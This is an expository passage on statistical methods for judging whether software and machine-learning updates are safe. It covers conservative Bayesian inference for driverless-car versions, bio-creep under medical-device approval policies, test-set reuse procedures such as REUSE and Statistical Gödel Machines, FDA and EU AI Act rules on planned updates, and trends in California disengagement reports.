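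Some regulators already accept arguments that a new system is no worse than its predecessor. In the United States, a manufacturer can get simplified approval for a medical device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as the one before. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) says that nobody seemed to have worked out mathematically what such arguments prove.

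### When old evidence counts in full

If the new version is certainly no worse than the old one, pooling their records is correct, because the new version meets any limit that the old one meets. Without that certainty, pooling overstates the evidence. If the old record gives 95% confidence that the old version meets a limit, and there is a 5% chance that the update made things worse, the assessor can count on only 90% confidence that the new version meets it, because the two 5% doubts may add up.

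Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor is too optimistic if they use everything known about the old system's failure probability as the prior for the new system, even when they are certain that the new system is no worse. The assessor might think this prior is cautious because of that certainty. In one example, the assessor's beliefs about the old system form a smooth curve with an average failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. The table gives the new system's expected failures per 100,000 demands after a test with no failures, first with the old curve as the prior and then in the worst case.

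| Clean demands by the new system | Old curve as prior | Worst case, certainly no worse | Worst case, 90% confident it is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47 | 50 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 | 13.8 | 23.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 11.4 |

The shortcut fails because the new system may improve on the old one only in cases where the old one was terrible, and may still be mediocre in those cases. Failure-free testing takes longer to rule out a mediocre system than a terrible one.

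The last column can never fall below 8.6, no matter how long the new system is tested without failure, because the assessor's 10% doubt might apply precisely to the cases in which the old system was excellent. That excellence would then not carry over to the new system. Littlewood and colleagues propose finding evidence that the old system may have no faults at all. In another example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands and 99% sure that the new one is no worse. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the new system's expected failure probability is still 1 in 1,000 in the worst case. If the assessor can also justify a 50% probability that the old system is fault-free, the figure drops to 2.9 in 100,000. A reactor's shutdown logic may be simple enough to justify such a belief, but a neural network that interprets camera images is too complex.

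### The two-version method

Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to give credit for clean miles by both versions. There are now two unknowns, the old version's death rate x and the new version's death rate y. A joint prior assigns a probability to every possible pair of rates, and the assessor again states only part of it:

- with confidence θ, the old version met its goal, so x is at most ε
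- with confidence φ, the new version is no worse, so y is at most x
- neither rate can be below the floor, here called p_min

The old version then drives n_A miles and the new version drives n_B miles, both without a death. The method finds the joint prior that fits the three statements and gives the least confidence that y is at or below the limit p. When φ is greater than 1 − θ, this worst-case prior puts all its probability on just three points.

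| Old version's rate | New version's rate | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| exactly ε | exactly ε | φ + θ − 1 |
| just above p | just above p | 1 − θ |
| p_min | just above p | 1 − φ |

In the first row, both versions only just meet the goal. In the second, both only just break the limit, which makes them hard to detect. In the third, a harmful update replaces a nearly perfect version with one that only just breaks the limit.

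Multiplying each prior probability by the chance of the two clean records gives three weights:

G = (φ + θ − 1) × (1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B)

B = (1 − θ) × (1 − p)^(n_A + n_B)

H = (1 − φ) × (1 − p_min)^n_A × (1 − p)^n_B

The assessor's confidence that the new version meets the limit is then at least G / (G + B + H).

Clean old miles reduce B, because a bad old version would probably have killed someone, but they barely affect H, because a nearly perfect old version would have had a clean record anyway. Only new miles can reduce the doubt about the update. If φ is 1, H disappears and the formula becomes the single-version one with n_A + n_B miles, which is equivalent to pooling the miles from both versions.

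Two statements with probabilities θ and φ are both true with probability at least φ + θ − 1, so the guaranteed confidence is zero if φ is 1 − θ or less. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the old version met its goal (θ) and only 10% confident that the new version is no worse (φ). The new version could be no worse only in the 10% of cases where the old version missed its goal, and it could miss the goal in those cases too. In the other 90%, the new version could be worse than the old one and break the limit. The assessor's two confidence levels therefore don't rule out the new version breaking the limit in every case.

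The same formula applies when an unchanged version moves to another city. φ is then the confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for it.

### What 69 million old miles are worth

The numbers from the single-version example are a limit p of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a goal ε 100 times lower, a θ of 90% and a target confidence of 95%. Solving the formula for the new miles gives, very nearly,

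n_B = ln(19 × [0.1 × (1 − p)^n_A + (1 − φ)] / [(φ − 0.1) × (1 − ε)^n_A]) / (p − ε)

After 69 million miles on the old version, (1 − p)^n_A is 0.471 and (1 − ε)^n_A is 0.993. If φ is 99%, the expression inside the logarithm is 19 × 0.0571 / 0.883, or about 1.23. Its logarithm is 0.206, and dividing by 1.079 × 10^−8 gives 19 million miles. The table shows the results for other values of φ and the time the fleet would need at 3.8 million miles a week.

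| Confidence φ that the update did no harm | Guaranteed confidence before the new version drives | New miles needed | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | none | 0 |
| 99% | 94% | 19 million | 5 |
| 95% | 90% | 73 million | 19 |
| 90% | 84% | 117 million | 31 |
| 80% | 74% | 177 million | 47 |

Zhao and colleagues work through 100%, 99% and 80%, and give the last requirement as around 170 million miles.

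A one-in-a-hundred doubt about the update requires five weeks of driving by the whole fleet. If each version lasts six weeks, as in the previous section's illustration, φ has to be almost 99% for the new version to qualify before it is replaced. A longer record from the old version can help only if φ is already high. With φ at 99%, 93 million miles driven by the old version would be enough for the new version to qualify without any driving of its own. With φ below about 96%, no old record would be enough, however long.

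### Why starting afresh can look cheaper

An assessor who is 80% sure that the update did no harm needs 177 million new miles. An assessor who ignores the old version and applies the original 90% prior to the new one needs only 69 million. Using the evidence from the old version therefore appears to increase the amount of testing needed.

The two assessors make different assumptions. The second is 90% confident that the new version itself met the goal. The first assumes nothing about the new version except how it compares with the old one, so the guaranteed starting confidence is only φ + θ − 1, or 70%. The 69 million old miles raise this to 74%, still well short of 90%. Without the old miles, the first assessor would have needed 194 million new ones, so the old record saves only 17 million.

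If the same developers built both versions in the same way, the assessor may be able to defend 90% confidence that each version meets the goal. Salako and colleagues give the formula for this case. With the same 69 million miles from the old version, the requirement falls from 19 to 11 million miles at a φ of 99%, from 73 to 47 million at 95%, and from 177 to 81 million at 80%.

The 81 million is still more than 69 million because the old version's clean miles can also reduce confidence in the new version. Part of the assessor's 90% confidence may come from cases in which the old version was very bad and the new one good. The old version's first clean miles rule those cases out, and the confidence that depended on them disappears. Zhao and colleagues advise against ignoring what is known about the old version, even when doing so would lower the requirement, although they think it useful to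 compare the two results. An assessor who suspects a 20% chance of harm should at least ask whether 90% confidence in the new version is still believable.

### When a longer record counts against the new version

With φ at 80%, the requirement falls as the old version drives further, reaching a minimum of 161 million new miles after about 358 million old ones. It then rises, and would be 258 million after 10 billion clean old miles.

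A version that only just met its goal of one death in about 9 billion miles would have a 34% chance of driving 10 billion miles without a death. A nearly perfect version would almost certainly do so. The long record therefore shifts belief towards the third point of the worst prior, where the old version is nearly perfect and the new one breaks the limit.

No fleet will reach this stage soon for claims about deaths, but it comes early for more ordinary claims. For example, if the goal is 1 failure in 1,000 demands, the limit is 1 in 100, θ is 90% and φ is 95%, the old record starts to count against the new version after about 290 failure-free demands.

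Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to a prior in which an excellent old version implies an inadequate new one, because experience would not normally support it. They treat the odd result as a reason to look for a belief that the assessor holds but has not stated. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) lets the assessor state such a belief. The belief is that the new version is no worse than the old with probability φ, whatever the old version's true failure rate. In the paper's examples, more success by the old version then always raises confidence in the new one. As the old version's record grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence in the new version before it has driven at all approaches φ.

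This stronger belief is reasonable when developers add an independent safety monitor and change nothing else. Unless the monitor itself causes failures, the new system fails only on demands where the old one also failed, so it can't be worse.

Retraining is different because whether it helps depends on how good the old version was. If the old version fails on 1 demand in 100, a retraining that newly breaks 1 in 1,000 can easily be an improvement overall. If the old version fails on 1 in a million, the same retraining makes it about a thousand times worse. A better old version has fewer failures to fix and more correct responses that retraining could break. The pattern in the worst prior is therefore not absurd for a retrained network, and an assessor should hesitate before claiming that φ is the same however good the old version was.

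### What could justify confidence in an update

In 2020, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case of anyone putting a number on the belief that a new system was no worse. The driverless-car examples that followed use invented values of φ. For a bug fix, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious value, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. Retraining doesn't always have even that advantage. If developers retrain on the same data with new random starting values, the old and new models are equally likely to be the better one. When Srivastava and colleagues did this with their credit-risk models, more than a fifth of the second model's errors were new. With φ at 50%, the fleet would need 303 million new miles, more than the 275 million that the 3/p rule requires without any prior belief.

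The record of past updates is a natural starting point. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a run of successes, 98 harmless updates out of 98 would justify 99% confidence that the next will be harmless. A team that updates weekly could have such a record in two years, but the updates would all need to be of a similar kind, because a history of small fine-tunes is weak evidence about a new architecture. Published records for language models are much less encouraging. In the earlier comparison of nine product families, safety improved in only five, which gives a φ of about 55% under a similar formula for mixed records.

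Nobody knows how past updates have affected the rate of rare failures. Finding out whether an update raised the death rate would have taken hundreds of millions of miles of driving both before and after it. A company can therefore build up a good record of how its updates affect minor crashes and still have almost no evidence of how they affect deaths.

A regression suite can raise the starting figure. Suppose that 90% of comparable updates did no harm and that harmless updates always pass the suite. If the suite catches half of the harmful ones, a pass raises φ from 90% to 95%. To raise it to 99%, the suite has to catch nine harmful updates in ten. Developers could estimate the share of harmful updates the suite catches by deliberately damaging some versions and testing them, provided that the damage resembles the harm retraining can cause.

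The share will be small for rare failures. With 2,000 cases drawn from the operational profile, the suite has an 86% chance of including at least one newly broken case if the update breaks 1 demand in 1,000, but only a 2% chance if it breaks 1 in 100,000. Developers usually build suites from past failures instead, and these suites are even less suitable here because newly broken demands are ones that the old version handled.

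Paired tests, in which both versions face the same demands, use the evidence more efficiently. Only the demands on which one version succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose that, out of 10,000 obstacles, the vehicle's new detector catches 7 that the old one missed and misses 3 that the old one caught. An assessor who began with no idea which way the disagreements would go can then be about 89% confident that the new detector is no worse. If the counts were 28 and 12 out of 40,000 obstacles, the confidence would be above 99%.

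That test is feasible for a detector that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000. For one that misses 1 in a million, getting the same 40 disagreements would take about 40 million obstacles. If the two versions never disagree, the test limits how much worse the new one could be but doesn't change φ. Comparing deaths is harder still, because two versions can't drive the same mile. Developers can replay recorded sensor data to both, but the other drivers in a recording don't react to what the new version does.

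Simulation avoids that problem because simulated drivers can react. It is also better suited to comparing two versions than to making absolute claims about the safety of either. A simulator that produces too few dangerous situations will make both versions look too safe, but it may still rank them correctly. The ranking is unreliable if the new version was trained in that simulator and the old one was not, or if the update changed how the software handles something the simulator leaves out.

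The comparison also has to cover the whole vehicle. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that used laser measurements to trigger emergency braking. They saved the network at successive stages of training and ran each saved version through the same scenarios until the car crashed or arrived. Then they replayed each run with the monitor on, letting it brake in the last two seconds before a crash, and counted the crashes it prevented. They found that more training could make the network a safer driver but the vehicle less safe, as in the fog example earlier. A high φ for the driving network alone therefore does not justify a high φ for the car.

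Developers could also restrict the training so that the new version stays close to the old one. Zhao and colleagues mention that this might support an argument that every update is an improvement, but they say that nobody has yet devised such an argument and that it is perhaps infeasible. The penalty that Yan and colleagues used still left far too many newly broken cases to support a claim about rare failures. A restriction may also prevent some of the repairs that retraining was meant to make, and φ depends on the balance between repairs and newly broken cases.

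A more reliable way to preserve behaviour is to keep the old detector running next to the new one and brake if either detects an obstacle. The pair then can't miss anything that the old one detects. This has the same structure as an added monitor, and it could justify a φ close to 1 for missed obstacles. It needs extra computing power, and the car brakes for either detector's false alarms. Terrosi and colleagues point out that hard braking can cause accidents, because the car behind may not stop in time. The claim about missed obstacles would therefore need a separate claim about unnecessary braking alongside it.

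### The objection that φ is only a judgement

A sceptic can fairly object that the mathematics depends on φ, a number somebody made up. Lowering φ from 99% to 95% nearly quadruples the new miles required.

The defence is that the simpler approaches rely on the same judgement without stating it. Pooling, for example, sets φ to 100%. We can also solve the formula for φ to find what a release decision assumes. To claim 95% confidence after 69 million miles on the old version and 10 million on the new one, a company with no other evidence about the new version must assume that φ is about 99.5%. A regulator can then ask why anyone should believe that fewer than 1 in 200 comparable updates do harm. Littlewood and colleagues recommend this kind of check on methods that give more optimistic answers.

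This is a good defence of the method, but it does not supply the missing evidence. If experts could defend any φ from 90% to 99%, the new version would need between 19 and 117 million miles, and a cautious assessor would have to require 117 million. The assessor also has some choice in how to express the beliefs, and different ways of stating "no worse" can give quite different answers. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to choose whichever statement gives the most favourable result.

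The formula also has a practical gap, because it covers only records with no failures. Developers often retrain because the old version failed, and Salako and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Driving the new miles on public roads also exposes people to a version that has not yet qualified. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes extending a new system's use in stages, so that the risk stays acceptable while safe operation builds the case for the next stage. If the new version starts on a tenth of the fleet and stays there, the 19 million miles take 50 weeks instead of five. A team that retrains every six weeks would by then have eight more versions waiting, and would need to establish for each one whether the update had made the system less safe.

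## Approving a long series of updates

A team that releases a new version every month makes 24 approval decisions in two years. Suppose it tests each update at the 5% level, so that an unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing. If all 24 updates are unacceptable, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 71%

Most real updates are better than that, but the chance of a wrong approval still grows with every bad update the team tests.

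The simplest fix is an error budget, which limits the chance of any wrong approval in the whole series. A team with a 5% budget and 24 planned updates can test each one at 5%/24, or about 0.2%. This is practical because the testing needed per version grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates. For the billing assistant's limit of 2.5%, each version would need 244 conversations without a serious failure instead of 120. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, it would need about 617,000 clean demands instead of 300,000.

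### Bio-creep

Even under a stricter test, small losses can accumulate if the test compares each update only with the version it replaces. Approval tests often require only that an update be "not much worse" than that version, since no test of finite length can show that it is exactly as good. Suppose the vehicle's detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, and the developers accept any update that raises the miss rate by no more than a tenth. After 20 updates that each use the full allowance, the detector misses about 6.7 in 1,000 (1.1^20). The probability of the fault tree's top event rises from 1.1 to 6.8 in 100,000, even if every approval correctly applied the team's rule.

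Medical statisticians call this bio-creep and know it from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied it in diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

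In one simulation, each update lowers one of two measures by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the next update does the reverse. Every update is acceptable compared with the one before it. But each pair of updates lowers both measures by 1.25 points, so after 20 approvals both have fallen by 12.5 points. A manufacturer could cause this decline without bad intent, for example by simplifying the model, switching to cheaper measurements or repeatedly overfitting the training data.

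Feng and colleagues compared six approval policies. The table shows the software's final sensitivity in two of their simulations. Specificity was almost the same in each case. In the "steady decline" column, the proposed updates follow the alternating pattern for 200 rounds. In the "ups and downs" column, they improve for 15 rounds and then alternate between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.

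| Policy | Steady decline | Ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 71.1% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Limit the number of bad approvals (BAC) | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Limit bad approvals relative to progress (BABR) | 77.7% | 79.9% |

When the policy compared each update only with the last approved version, it let through about nine updates in the steady decline, and the software lost about 7 points on both measures. Comparing updates with the original prevented most of that loss, but once the software had become much better than the original, an update could make it much worse and still pass. In the simulation with ups and downs, the software therefore ended with only about half the gain it kept under the stricter policies.

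### How the error-controlling policies work

Under BAC ("bad approval count"), an update has to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. The alternating pattern fails at its second step because the software would then be worse than the original on both measures. In the simulation, BAC approved about one update per run and then stopped.

The policy runs its comparisons in order, from the oldest approved version to the newest, and stops at the first failure. It can run all of them at the same significance level without increasing the risk of approving a bad update. To be approved, a bad update must pass the comparison with the earliest version it is unacceptable against, and the chance of that is at most the significance level of that one test.

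BAC also has an error budget. In the simulations, Feng and colleagues limited the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive rounds to 0.2. If the budget is spread evenly, each update can be tested at about the 1.3% level. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the 15-round window. If the budget had to last forever, it would run out, and the policy would stop approving even good updates. The window avoids this but weakens the guarantee. Over 150 rounds, the policy could make as many as two bad approvals on average.

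BABR limits the ratio of bad approvals to benchmarks, which are approved versions that have proved better than the previous benchmark with no allowance for losses. Each new benchmark raises the number of bad approvals allowed, so a manufacturer that makes real progress gets more leeway. If the policy counted all approvals instead of benchmarks, a manufacturer could easily exploit it by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

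BAC and BABR both delay good updates. In a simulation where every proposed update improved both measures by 4 points, sensitivity averaged 79.0% over 20 rounds when the manufacturer approved every update, compared with 75.3% under BAC and 75.7% under BABR. Sensitivity reached about 80% by the end under all three policies.

A more serious limitation is that both policies assume a constant patient population. When Feng and colleagues simulated changing conditions in which a bad update could look good for a while, the software's sensitivity averaged 68.7% under BAC, compared with 71.2% if the manufacturer never updated it.

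### When the population changes

In a follow-up, Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposed learning the approval policy from experience. The method, L2A ("learning to approve"), runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving everything at once to approving nothing. Each strategy has a weight that determines its influence on the software's predictions. After each batch of monitoring data, L2A multiplies a strategy's weight by

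e^(−λ × loss)

where the loss is the strategy's average error on that batch and λ sets the speed of learning. With λ = 1.6, about the average in Feng's simulations, a strategy with a loss of 0.3 loses 27% of its weight in each round relative to a strategy with a loss of 0.1. After ten rounds, only about 4% of its relative weight is left.

The software can also abstain from making a prediction, for a fixed penalty. Always abstaining is one of the strategies, so L2A can switch to it when the updates are bad. Feng proves that the average loss, including penalties for abstaining, stays below the fixed penalty plus a chosen margin. The proof requires a known limit on how much the population can change over a few rounds.

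Feng tested L2A on intensive-care records from 2009 to 2019, using a model that predicted hospital deaths and was due for retraining every quarter. Without updates, the original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. L2A kept the average loss at about 0.08. Approving every update without testing did slightly better, at 0.075, because the updates happened to be good. In a second test, models predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews. The original model's average error grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars, and L2A did almost as well as the best fixed policy.

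L2A's guarantee is too loose for most failure-probability claims. In the simulations, Feng set the loss assigned to abstaining equal to the original model's loss and the margin to 60% of that, so the guarantee allowed an average loss 1.6 times the original's. The guarantee also covers an average over the whole period, so one very bad version could be in service for a while. The system also needs a safe way to abstain, such as a billing assistant passing a dispute to a human. A car has no such option when it meets an obstacle.

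### Reusing one test set

BAC and BABR test every update on data that arrive after the manufacturer has proposed it. Labelled data are expensive, so many developers instead keep one test set and run every new version on it. As with a regression suite, later versions can adapt to the test items instead of the job, because the developers keep and build on changes that scored well by luck. Dividing the 5% among the tests doesn't solve this, because the calculation assumes that the test items didn't influence which updates the developers proposed.

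In September 2026, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, presented a procedure called REUSE that accounts for this influence. They designed it for AI agents that modify themselves, but a human team could use it too. It works as follows:

1. Before development begins, the assessor draws n test items at random from the operational profile and keeps them hidden.
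2. In each round, the developers propose up to K candidates, using any other data they like.
3. The assessor runs each candidate and the current version on all the test items. A win is an item on which only the candidate succeeds, and a loss is an item on which only the current version does.
4. The assessor calculates how likely a fair coin would be to produce at least that many wins. The candidate passes if this probability is below the round's threshold.
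5. If several candidates pass, the assessor promotes the one with the largest gain. The developers learn only which candidate won promotion, or that none did. They never see a score.

The guarantee depends on the last step. Once the developers' other data and random choices are fixed, their proposals in round 10 depend on the test set only through the nine decisions they have heard. The number of possible sequences of decisions is limited, and each sequence leads to a definite set of candidates, so in principle someone could have listed every candidate before anyone looked at the test items. REUSE therefore budgets for every possible comparison, including those that never arose.

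If p of the first t − 1 rounds ended in a promotion, there are C(t − 1, p) ways to choose those rounds and K^p ways to choose the winners. Each of these histories leads to K candidates in round t. With a total budget of α, the allowance for each comparison is

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

The terms t(t + 1) and (p + 1)(p + 2) keep the sum of all the allowances at or below α, however long the process runs. So with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the series actually improves average performance on the operational profile.

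### The smallest gain that REUSE can detect

Budgeting for so many histories makes the test very strict. Take round 10 after 3 promotions, with 8 candidates per round and a 5% budget. There are 84 × 512 = 43,008 possible histories and 344,064 possible comparisons, so

δ = 0.05 / (110 × 20 × 344,064) ≈ 6.6 × 10^−11

or about 1 in 15 billion. Sun and colleagues show that the smallest gain the test can reliably detect is about

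√(2 × d × ln(2/δ) / n)

where d is the share of items on which the two versions get different results. With 10,000 test items and 5% disagreement, this is √(2 × 0.05 × 24.1 / 10,000) = 0.0155, or about 1.6 percentage points. The versions would differ on about 500 items, and the candidate would need roughly 328 wins and 172 losses. In a one-off test at the 5% level, 269 wins and 231 losses would be enough.

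The limit rises as promotions accumulate. By round 100, after 30 promotions, the candidate would need a gain of more than 3.5 points. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a class of similar tests, a limit that rises much more slowly would eventually allow a false improvement to be promoted. In their proof, the developers submit small real improvements, each bundled with a meaningless tweak. They learn from a promotion that the tweak happens to raise the score on the test set. They then combine the tweaks that raise the score into one candidate, which scores well on the test set but is no better in use.

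### The REUSE experiment

Sun and colleagues tested the procedure on a program that predicts whether a patch of land has a particular type of forest cover, using data such as elevation and soil type. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to 8 changes to the program in each of 200 rounds. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and measured the true effect of each promotion on 50,000 separate examples. A promotion counted as false if the new version was no better than the old one on those examples. The table gives the totals for a fixed test set of 2,000 items.

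| Method | Promotions | False promotions | Average final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the highest scorer | 390 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Same rule, but modify any of the four best versions so far | 429 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 193 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Divide the 5% by all 1,600 comparisons | 38 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 |

The worst method made 89 false promotions out of 429, or 20.7%, and REUSE made none. With a larger test set of 10,000 items, promoting the highest scorer still produced 71 false promotions, while REUSE and dividing the 5% evenly produced none. Dividing the 5% evenly gave a final gain of 6.90 points, close to REUSE's 7.19.

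The false promotions did little damage to the end result, since promoting the highest scorer produced the same final gain as REUSE. They matter more when someone relies on each version being better than the last. Part of REUSE's efficiency seems to come from its use of other data. Its language model could build up changes on 20,000 development examples and submit them only when they looked promising. In ten further runs, it used the fixed test set only about four times per run. A variant that used the test set in every round also made no false promotions, but it promoted one change per run instead of three.

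### What an error budget can do for rare failures

A system that fails on 1 demand in 100,000 can improve by at most 0.001 percentage points, less than 1/1,500 of the 1.6-point detection limit. It has a 90% chance of completing a test set of 10,000 items without a failure, in which case no update can score higher.

With the same allowance in round 10, even a flawless new version would need at least 35 wins, which are items it passes and the old version fails. This is because 35 heads in a row is the shortest run from a fair coin that is unlikely enough to meet the allowance. The old version would fail about 35 times in 3.5 million test items. If the new version instead fixed 7 failures per million demands and introduced 2, it would halve the failure rate, but showing this would take about 17 million items.

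REUSE could also promote an update that makes rare failures more common. Suppose a candidate gains 2 points in ordinary accuracy while its rate of severe failures rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The test set would contain only about one severe failure, so the candidate would probably pass. The guarantee would still be true, because it covers the average score. An error budget can therefore stop a series of updates from lowering ordinary performance, but a claim about severe failures needs its own test. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 requires either the 617,000 fresh demands per version calculated above or evidence from something that does not change, such as a frozen safety channel.

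### Fresh data for every decision

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for complex learning systems. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test. The developers can use any data to choose a candidate, but they must then freeze it and test it on newly drawn data. The kth test has the level

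0.05 / [k(k + 1)]

which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These levels add up to 5% however many tests there are, and failed tests use up their share too. The chance of ever accepting an update that is not an improvement is therefore at most 5%.

Testing each update on fresh data removes the need to correct for possible histories. With 10,000 new items per test and 5% disagreement, the tenth test can detect a gain of about 0.9 points. REUSE with a single candidate per round would need a gain of about 1.3 points after 3 promotions. But ten fresh tests use 100,000 items, while REUSE needs only the original 10,000, so the better choice depends on the cost of labelled data.

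Wu and colleagues report mixed results for the Statistical Gödel Machine. They first tested it on simple numerical software whose true success rates they knew. Adopting every update that looked good on eight examples led to at least one wrong adoption in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no wrong adoptions in 2,000 runs, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test of each update also made no wrong adoptions and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the machine.

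In synthetic tests, the Statistical Gödel Machine cut the share of runs with a wrong adoption from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all of the wrong adoptions it avoided were updates with no effect, not harmful ones. It also rejected more useful updates, so its final performance was lower.

Wu and colleagues then tested the procedure on two updates to an image classifier. The first gained 11.9 points on 25,000 test draws, and the procedure accepted it. The second looked 0.4 points better during development but had 401 wins and 405 losses in the test, so the procedure kept the old version. These two decisions show that the method can run on a real model, but not how often it would be wrong over a long series of updates. In a 2026 revision of the paper, they stopped counting several earlier learning results as certified improvements.

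A lifetime budget can also bring updating to a halt. Wu and colleagues prove that if each test can supply only a limited amount of evidence, the expected number of updates the procedure ever accepts is finite, so updating eventually stops unless the tests keep growing. Feng and colleagues faced the same problem with BAC. As a compromise, they suggested that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years and an automatic policy approve the updates in between.

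### How regulators handle planned updates

In American regulation of medical software, one expert review can already cover several later updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved only locked algorithms, but a manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its marketing application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says the plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require a new application.

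The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper, which prompted the work by Feng and colleagues. The agency published draft guidance in April 2023, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. The National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the next version to December 4, 2024 and the current one to August 18, 2025. FDA guidance is not legally binding, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has finalized principles for other countries that want to adopt such plans.

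Devices built on generative AI may get different rules. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on them, and its announcement (FDA, 2026) invites comments on risk assessment, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, neither of which measures how often the output is wrong.

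The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements (Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*). If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment are exempt. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes. But a new software architecture that may affect compliance makes the product a new system. The definition of a substantial modification is still vague, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*.

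The European rule will not matter in practice until the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed those duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

Neither the FDA's summary of its guidance nor Article 43(4) of the AI Act calls for a failure probability. Article 9 of the Act comes closer, since it requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand. A provider could choose a failure probability as one of those thresholds, but the Act does not set a value.

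The FDA's summary and Article 43(4) also do not specify which earlier versions an update has to match. A manufacturer could therefore propose a plan that compares each update only with the last version, the policy that produced bio-creep in the simulations. A reviewer can prevent this by asking the manufacturer to name the comparison versions in the plan, set an error budget for the whole series and state how often it will reuse the test data.

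## What field records across versions can show

Engineers use field records of released updates in two ways. They fit a trend to the failures of past versions and project it forward, or they monitor the current version for signs that it fails more often than it should. Projection is informative about the next version only if the next update resembles the earlier ones. Monitoring avoids that assumption, but it works only if failures occur often enough to estimate their rate.

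### Treating each update as a repair

A reliability growth model describes a system whose developers keep fixing it. It treats every update as a repair and estimates how quickly the failure rate falls. In the simplest form, the rate changes by the same percentage each month:

expected failures in month t = miles driven in month t × e^(α + βt)

α sets the starting rate, and the rate is multiplied by e^β each month. If β is −0.05, the rate falls by about 5% a month. Statisticians call the model log-linear because the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line. The model includes miles as the exposure because without them, a fleet that drove more each month would seem to be getting worse.

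Pan and colleagues fitted this model to reports from California, where companies that test self-driving cars with a human at the wheel must report every disengagement. A disengagement happens when the car leaves autonomous mode, either because the system hands over control or because the driver takes it. The data cover 479 disengagements from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019.

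| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% range for the monthly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved. A 7% monthly decline would reduce Cruise's rate by 58% in a year. Zoox shows no trend, but it drove only about 98,000 miles, so a trend could easily go undetected.

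Waymo's result depends on how much random variation the model allows. The basic model assumes that disengagements are independent, but the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what independence would produce. Under that model, Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to be falling slightly. When Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variance, they could no longer distinguish the fall from no change, and they concluded that the right response was to keep monitoring instead of reporting progress.

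### What the curve assumes

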